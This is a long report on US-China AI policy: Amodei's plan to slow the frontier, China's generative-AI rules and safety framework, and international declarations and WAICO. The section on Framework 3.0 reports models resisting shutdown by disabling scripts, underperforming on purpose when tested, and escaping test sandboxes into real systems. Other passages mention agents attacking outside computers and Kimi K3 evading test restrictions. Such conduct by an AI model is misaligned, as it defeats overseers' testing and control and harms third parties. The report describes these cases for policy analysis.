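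If the estimate is roughly right, a slower leader would leave China with fewer new models to learn from. China would also gain less from copying as the gap closed, since there would be less left to copy. Catching up would then be easier for China than advancing the frontier by itself. thezvi makes a similar distinction in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and thinks the American lead is safer than Amodei does.

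Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, which also helps the leader. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. If the same relation holds, American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

Published methods can help followers catch up, though. If American laboratories slowed their training but their researchers kept publishing, Chinese laboratories could keep learning new methods while the models they were trying to match barely improved. They could also still distill existing models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its programming skill from being copied,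 because the customer sees the code and can test whether it runs.

The simple formula also assumes that AI progresses at a steady pace. Amodei wants to slow down because it no longer does, now that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI. If progress speeds up, an eight-month lead could mean a much larger gap in capability next year than it does today, so giving it up would be a bigger sacrifice.

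### A coalition that slows down first

Amodei proposes that democracies use their lead over China to slow AI development, and that they widen the lead at the same time. His September essay sets out three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, so that they can confirm what it is doing. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies seek coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei does not insist on this order, and Anthropic committed straight away to giving evaluators this access.

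The democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow by more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong in those projects, China could then dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

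Amodei proposes lengthening the lead by refusing to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on unauthorised distillation and tightening security at AI companies. Anthropic makes the same case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly have to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so these measures would also help its business.

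For the talks with China, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, which Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* sets out from the most feasible to the least:

1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly run through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.
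4. A substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

The speed limit is modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. Amodei argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

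The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and is mostly about American law. It proposes legislation to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit AI self-improvement and the pace of the frontier. Amodei considers it promising to wait 60 to 90 days before a frontier model may help develop the next one, and Anthropic will start by trying a 14-day wait. The essay also supports three bills on chips. It rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

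In practice, the frontier developers in this coalition of democracies would be American companies. The allies would mainly contribute the supply chain, especially ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, complains that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everybody. But having so few companies makes the plan more practical, because they answer to one government and can agree on limits much faster than 190 states can.

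Widening the lead may make the last step, persuading China to join, harder. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's plan to the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race ahead. The model's formulas support this worry. Between equals, as described above, a state will match the other's pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the leader would win nine times out of ten, the laggard won't match its pause until that ratio reaches about 3.7, because a state that is losing has more to gain from cutting corners. The leader will pause alone once the ratio passes about 1. In this model, chip controls make it easier for the United States to slow down alone but harder to persuade China to join.

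The controls could still be useful in a negotiation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also expect a longer lead to give the United States more leverage. But leverage works only if China can gain something by agreeing. In his second essay, Amodei would seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give China no reason to sign.

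A large lead can also be dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and wants to convince its rival that it would not use that advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. If the rival isn't convinced, it may start a conflict while it still can. Amodei's essay seems to have done little to convince Beijing. The Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

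### Rules at home

Many safety rules do not depend on China. A law that makes American companies test their models protects people from American models, including people who never chose to use them. OpenAI's swarm attacked third parties, so no customer could have prevented the harm by switching to another company. The New Indian Express adds that liability is the right tool for such harm but works only after the harm has happened.

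Such rules seem unlikely to slow American AI development much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at ten to one, worth one to two years, and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". If that means a pace 2 percent slower, an eight-month lead would last 400 months. That is too far ahead to plan for, but it shows how much less a testing requirement would reduce the lead than a pause would.

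A rule that delays releases might set the United States back even less. ChinaTalk gives the example of American laboratories holding back each model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then go without about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. But the public would wait longer for better models, and the delay would not slow the growth of capabilities, because the laboratories would still have those models internally.

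Trump's adviser David Sacks takes the opposite view. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports his warning that the United States could lose the race if it creates "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, because its lead is only six to nine months and "every month counts". The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expresses the same fear. The argument for it is serious, because nobody knows the exact size of the lead, regulators tend to add rules more readily than they remove them, and if AI keeps speeding up its own development, a few months lost now could be impossible to regain.

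Much of this disagreement comes from people having different rules in mind. If an agency had to approve each large training run and took eight months to do so, the result would be close to the full pause in the table above, and Sacks would be right to worry. But a requirement to test models before release, or to let evaluators in, would leave laboratories free to keep working. If every month counts, the 6.5 months that the Institute for Progress attributes to distillation matter far more than Anthropic's six weeks. Security regulation that made model weights harder to steal and models harder to copy would protect the lead.

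No American rule applies to a model that a Chinese company trains in China and publishes for anyone to download. The only binding rules on such a model before its release are Beijing's.

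## What does China already require of its own AI developers?

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. A company that launches a chatbot in mainland China must follow legal rules on training data, the chatbot's answers and users' privacy, and must normally send the government a safety assessment before launch. A company that develops a model without offering a service has far fewer duties. Chinese officials have warned about models that deceive their testers or break out of test environments, but so far mostly in non-binding guidance.

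China's binding rules for AI developers are in general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and in ministerial measures that each cover one kind of AI service. In early December 2026 China still had no dedicated national AI law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026).

### One chatbot, from training to launch

A company building a general-purpose chatbot in China gets most of its obligations from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. AGORA provides an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures apply to anyone who provides generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies,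 universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

The company's first duties concern training data. It must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. It must also work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, the company must train them, give them clear rules and spot-check their work. It must also take steps against discrimination. The chatbot must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", so it may not produce content that incites subversion or separatism.

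The company owes these duties as a service provider, so they depend on a launch that may be many months away. If it trained a model on unlawfully obtained data and then shelved the model, it would not have broken the Interim Measures, though it might well have broken another law.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court advised judges that developers may generally train, within reasonable limits, on personal information that people have published themselves, unless they have clearly refused. Under the advice, developers need consent if the effect on the person is significant. Greenberg Traurig explains that the advice guides courts in applying existing laws and is not itself legislation.

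The next requirement is a security assessment. The draft Measures would have required one for every public service, but the final text, according to the Library of Congress (2023), requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about the news could plausibly sway public opinion, so the Hangzhou company should expect to need an assessment. It submits the assessment report when it files its service with the regulator, following a technical document reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The document also instructs providers to pay close attention to AI's long-term risks, but this is hard to enforce.

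A developer that connects its app to a model already on file only has to register with the local branch of the regulator. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, or about two a day. The regulator did not announce how many it had turned away, so these figures don't show how strict the system is.

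At launch the company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place. Rules on "deep synthesis" that took effect in January 2023 also require it to label generated images and video. Since September 2025, separate measures have required visible labels on generated text and audio too, and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

The duties continue after launch. If the company finds illegal content, it must stop the chatbot from generating more, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. If it finds a customer using the chatbot for illegal activities, it must warn, restrict or cut off that customer, keep the records and report the case to the authorities. It must also run a complaints system, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information and keep children from becoming dependent on the chatbot.

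Chinese regulators can inspect an AI company at any stage of its service. The company must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how its algorithms work, and must give the inspectors technical help. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. For violations that other laws do not cover, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

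### Newer laws

The National People's Congress Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new article on AI mostly promises state support for research, algorithms, training data and computing power. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* also mentions stronger ethical oversight and risk monitoring. The amendment's higher fines have more force. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), an ordinary network operator now faces a fine of up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000 yuan, for failures with grave consequences, such as a large data leak. The maximum for operators of critical infrastructure is 10 million yuan. A leading AI company could easily pay either sum, so an order to suspend its chatbot is probably the greater threat.

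Two sets of measures from 2026 go further into how companies design AI. In March, several government bodies issued ethical review rules that require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. In April, the CAC and four other bodies published measures on "human-like interaction services", such as AI companions (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*). The measures took effect on 15 July.

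If the Hangzhou company sold its chatbot as a virtual friend, these measures would require a safety assessment before launch and another when the chatbot reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins). Most Western proposals for frontier models would instead require a test when a model reached a certain level of capability, however few people used it.

### What the binding rules leave out

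The exemption for research matters because some of the worst dangers can arise before an AI system is released to the public. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in the summer of 2026 did not come from a public chatbot. A similar accident inside a Chinese laboratory would probably fall outside the Interim Measures, although the Cybersecurity Law and criminal law could still apply.

Another gap in Chinese law involves open-weight models, the models that most concern foreign governments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who founded Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that simply releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The Interim Measures apply to DeepSeek's own chatbot, but they may not apply to the weights DeepSeek publishes. A company that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to comply, but a company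 doing the same in Brazil would not.

Unlike the United States, China requires many companies to complete a safety procedure before launch. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rejected mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The American arrangement focuses on cybersecurity, while a Chinese assessment deals much more with what a chatbot tells its users.

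### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, and security, in the sense of protection against enemies and disorder. So translators call the same procedure a "security assessment" in the Interim Measures and a "safety assessment" in the supporting technical document.

In the Shanghai conference account by Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo writes that *anquan* in Chinese policy has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to the risk that AI escapes human control or helps people make weapons. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice it means security and control of information. The 1,245 services China has on file have therefore not necessarily been tested for whether they could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

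The word also lets Chinese officials group problems that Americans would treat separately. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports. One risk he had in mind was that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The government's main guidance on AI risk also lists foreign export controls as a danger to the supply chain, alongside software flaws and hidden back doors.

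### Framework 3.0

That guidance is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, drafted the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's direction. It published the first version in September 2024 and has revised it every September since.

The framework has become more concrete about loss of control with each version. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework already recognised loss of control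 and the use of AI to build weapons of mass destruction as risks.

Version 3.0 describes behaviour that developers and researchers have already reported. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Others escaped an isolated test environment to raise their scores and broke into real systems outside it. TC260 warns that such behaviour undermines safety testing, since a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

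In the preface, TC260 also sees signs that models are optimising themselves in a self-accelerating way, and urges vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what humans can foresee and control. Amodei wants to limit the pace of AI development for a similar reason, but TC260 proposes no such limit, and its principles still give first priority to promoting AI innovation.

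In the framework, TC260 is also fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy.

The framework is not binding. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, says Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment suggest in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulation, which gives companies another reason to heed it. They also found that Alibaba and Huawei, two of the companies it addresses, contributed to it.

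Zhao points out that the framework calls for developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legally enforceable right to observe those checks. Regulators can conduct their own inspections, and developers may hire an outside assessor. American evaluators have no legal right to observe such checks either, since Amodei's plan for outside evaluators is not law.

Officials acknowledge weaknesses in Chinese testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the cyberspace authorities, said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards in models. A colleague from a government research institute described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. That could become serious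 oversight, but the outside checks would need some legal force.

### Counterparts to foreign safety institutes

Britain has an AI Security Institute and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but China divides the equivalent work among several organisations.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the Chinese body closest in name to a national AI safety institute. It appeared at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 as a network of existing institutions, and it gives foreigners a point of contact. Its leaders include three prominent scholars, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao. It can bring experts together, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model.

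Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the most technical skill. It trains its own InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. Its AI45 programme studies subjects such as interpretability, or what happens inside a model. Training large models gives its researchers experience that outside testers often lack, but it also gives the laboratory a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal authority to demand models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before launch, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

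Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on evaluation standards that countries could share and ways to measure how mature a company's safety practices are. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi, focuses on which risks to test for. Its ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous agents, robots, AI in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. Both institutes can propose tests and standards, but neither can make developers use them, because the Interim Measures reserve inspections for government departments.

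These limits matter more for enforcement than for scientific work. Xue, Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, sat on the steering committee of a 2026 research agenda on AI safety with Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that the contributors took part as individuals. They could help design a joint test, but the CAC or another ministry would have to require Chinese companies to take it.

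Foreign institutes can also test China's open-weight models without a partner. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment's restrictions at the British institute, The Straits Times reports.

### How seriously do Chinese laboratories take loss of control?

Graylin and Triolo attended the July 2026 conference in Shanghai and came away with different impressions. Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. He reports that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. Several people told him that American chip controls make the problem worse, because a laboratory short of compute is more likely to skimp on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

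Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the previous year's conference. He was struck by President Xi's opening speech, which one leading safety researcher joked he could have written himself. Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain under human control, according to the translation in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Triolo also cites a presentation by Zhou on testing models and agents continuously during development.

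The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different people. Graylin's claim about priorities concerns commercial laboratories, and he adds that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo's best evidence comes from those institutions and from Xi. The published testing work he describes is by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute, and he gives no comparable example from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Shanghai AI Laboratory has also written a framework with Concordia AI, a safety research group, that calls for tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. This work is good evidence that China has people who know how to run such tests, but much weaker evidence that the companies with the strongest models run them.

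They do disagree about the regulators. Graylin thought the authorities still cared mainly about politically sensitive content, and expected proposals about loss of control to get little support. Events since July count somewhat against this view. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, urged particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Framework 3.0 came out two weeks later. The next day the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

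Speeches and guidance commit a government to little, and MIRI, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Binding rules would be better evidence. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

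A broader law may follow. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China was speeding up AI legislation to cover everything from development to use. He also said that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. If the final law includes those duties and applies them to unreleased models, a Chinese laboratory would have to report a dangerous failure during training.

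## What has China proposed, joined and declined in international forums and standards bodies?

China has signed most of the broad international statements on AI since 2023, sponsored a UN resolution and founded its own organisation. None of these limits what a Chinese laboratory may build. China has not joined several texts under which developers would accept outside tests or shared risk thresholds, and in 2026 the United States did not join them either.

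### Summits and declarations

In October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, President Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It is China's own statement of principles and creates no duties. China called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system, and for humans to keep control of the technology. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, a day after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips.

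At Bletchley, China signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to work together to identify the risks, but did not promise any particular tests or limits. On the second day, a smaller group that included Britain and the United States, but not China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

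China took part in the ministers' meeting at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the resulting statement, which called for work on shared thresholds for severe risks. One Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the safety commitments that developers made there.

At the Paris summit of February 2025, by contrast, China signed the statement and the United States refused. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, counts 58 countries that backed the statement, which promoted inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also refused, and both governments complained that the text lacked operational clarity and neglected national security. A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, including both China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on access to AI and digital infrastructure.

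Nawar believes Washington accepted the New Delhi text because it was purely voluntary, while the Paris one could lead to supranational rules. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so its subject and tone probably mattered more to Washington than its legal form. Both summits gave less attention to safety than Bletchley had, so China's signatures there are weak evidence of what it would accept on safety.

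China did not sign either of the two most recent texts, which are more specific than the earlier ones. The first was the Norwegian and Finnish leaders' call for mandatory testing in September 2026. The second was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November, according to The Next Web.

| Text | China | United States | What signatories support |
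|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Cooperation on identifying risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation on access and infrastructure |
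| Norwegian–Finnish call, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Mandatory independent testing of frontier models |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents |

None of the six texts is legally binding. China signed the ones that kept to general principles and stayed out of the ones that mentioned tests or thresholds. One possible reason is that outside testing would let foreigners see inside Chinese laboratories. Another is that Beijing dislikes joining texts that American allies have drafted, but this probably mattered less than the content, since China signed at the Bletchley and Paris summits, which American allies also hosted. The organisers may also not have invited China every time.

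### The United Nations track

China has been most active at the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the resolution as linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. Four months earlier the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and each country backed the other's text. Such resolutions are recommendations, so they don't require rich countries to pay for computers elsewhere. China and Zambia also chair a "Group of Friends" of about 80 countries and UN bodies, which holds seminars on building AI capacity.

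China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan's thirteen points cover subjects such as safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Xinhua's full text, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" and names the UN as the "main channel" for governing it. Like the 2023 initiative, the plan is a proposal by one government and does not bind any other.

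China also supported the two new UN bodies on AI, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both originated in a September 2024 report by a UN advisory body. World leaders endorsed the idea that month in the Global Digital Compact, and Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the result as a compromise at the "minimum common denominator". Western governments mostly wanted the panel to be made up of independent experts chosen on merit, while many developing countries wanted states to have a say in choosing its members.

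When the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for norms and standards based on international consensus and criticised "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. Only the United States opposed the whole effort to govern AI internationally. It objected again in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted by a large majority to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on the impact of AI, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

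The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum where all 193 member states met with companies, academics and civil society. Delegates discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

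Nobody in Geneva negotiated a binding text. The panel presented its findings, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Some participants in a later expert discussion saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract and could not see what would come next.

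CSIS argues that China favours governance through the UN because it can weaken American leadership there and win goodwill while Washington withdraws. Chinese scholars give a different reason. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that a few countries and companies should not write the rules for everyone. The two explanations are compatible, because a government can believe that a forum is fair and also prefer it because many of its members are friendly.

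### Why China's position appeals to developing countries

Nearly all of these texts repeat the same positions. China wants every state to have an equal say and to choose its own domestic rules. It says that poorer countries have a right to develop AI, and that richer ones should help them. It wants the UN to be the main forum, it promotes open-source technology, and it opposes blocs that keep technology from outsiders.

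Xi combined these positions in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in his first keynote in the nine years of the World AI Conference. He said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country but rather a symphony" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). He criticised the "overstretching" of national security, by which Chinese officials usually mean American technology controls, and warned against "historical injustice in AI".

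This message appeals to many governments because they are more worried about missing out on AI than about its most extreme dangers. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building includes training engineers, getting access to compute and learning to regulate AI.

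A finance minister in a poor country has clear reasons to choose that order. The country has no frontier laboratory to regulate. A treaty that slowed American and Chinese laboratories might protect its citizens from a catastrophe, but they would get that protection whether or not their government signed. A data centre or a hundred trained engineers would be a visible benefit at home. Governments that choose this order may still care about safety, and some capacity-building is also safety work, because a ministry needs skilled staff to test the systems it buys.

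Yao describes the fear behind this as one of an "intelligence divide", in which countries without compute, data in their own languages or skilled people will supply data, buy finished products and follow rules that others wrote. He recommends building capacity together instead of simply transferring technology, since a country that only receives equipment may become dependent on the supplier. He cites Malaysia as a country that has gone further. There, the company Skyvast Cloud runs Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's open models, and a national platform uses locally adapted Zhipu models.

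That example also shows a weakness in the argument. Malaysia can keep running an open-weight model that it has downloaded, but it still depends on China for new chips and new models. Basu warns that a Chinese model may also censor its answers, for instance by refusing to discuss the right to protest. If Beijing restricts exports of its best models, as some reports from July suggested, Chinese diplomats will find it harder to present open technology as a principle.

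Sovereignty also protects China's own system, because an agreement that lets each government decide what AI output its citizens may see would let China keep censoring its chatbots. Basu argued in May 2026 that Beijing was trying to spread a state-centred view of technology, but that developing countries had not accepted it wholesale. He found that they bought Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars but had not endorsed the new institutions Beijing proposed, though many joined one two months later.

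### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, when he presented the Action Plan. China and 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to see that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters are in Shanghai. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a Council makes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat carries out its decisions.

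The organisation's planned work is mostly practical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) adds coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. Neither list includes inspecting laboratories or limiting frontier models. Unlike the summit declarations, WAICO is based on a treaty, but its members have given it the kind of work a development agency might do.

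In his speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. China will also set up cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union. The training offer is modest. The Group of 77, the developing countries' coalition at the UN, has more than 130 members, so 1,000 places a year would come to seven or eight per country.

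#### Members and absentees

Ten of the 29 founders are African and 12, including China, are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The rest are Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua. The group includes several of China's close partners, but also large democracies such as Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa.

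Eight more countries signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Tanzania signed even though one of its officials had ranked America first in AI that month, so countries evidently don't have to prefer Chinese technology to join a Chinese-led body. Kazakhstan is a clearer case, because it joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

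No member of the G7 or the European Union was among WAICO's founders, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. The absence of several developing countries is more awkward for China. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are fellow members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, but none of them was among the first 37 signatories. Thailand's leader came to Shanghai for the conference, yet Thailand is not on the list of founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. India's absence matters most, because it has more people than any other country and hosted the New Delhi summit, and WAICO can hardly claim to represent the developing world without it.

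By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. A ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days later, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

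#### Rival or complement?

Those who see WAICO as a rival to the UN process think China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN produces anything binding. In this view, the absence of Western democracies is deliberate, because China can lead more easily without them. Basu expects China to use the organisation to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. The Business Times argues that Western observers are wrong to dismiss WAICO as symbolic, since it could influence how countries adopt AI even without formal authority over them.

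In 2025 the BRICS leaders, including China's, adopted a declaration on AI governance that rejected fragmentation and duplication and called for the UN to remain at the centre. A year later, in tension with that position, China founded a separate organisation whose subject overlaps with the UN's.

On the other reading, WAICO does work that the UN wants done but cannot yet fund. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to provide skills, data and affordable compute, and more than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN training network. WAICO's programme is much the same. Guterres attended the signing and called the new body a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He would probably have been less welcoming had he seen it as a threat to the UN,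 although a secretary-general also has reasons to stay on good terms with a permanent member of the Security Council.

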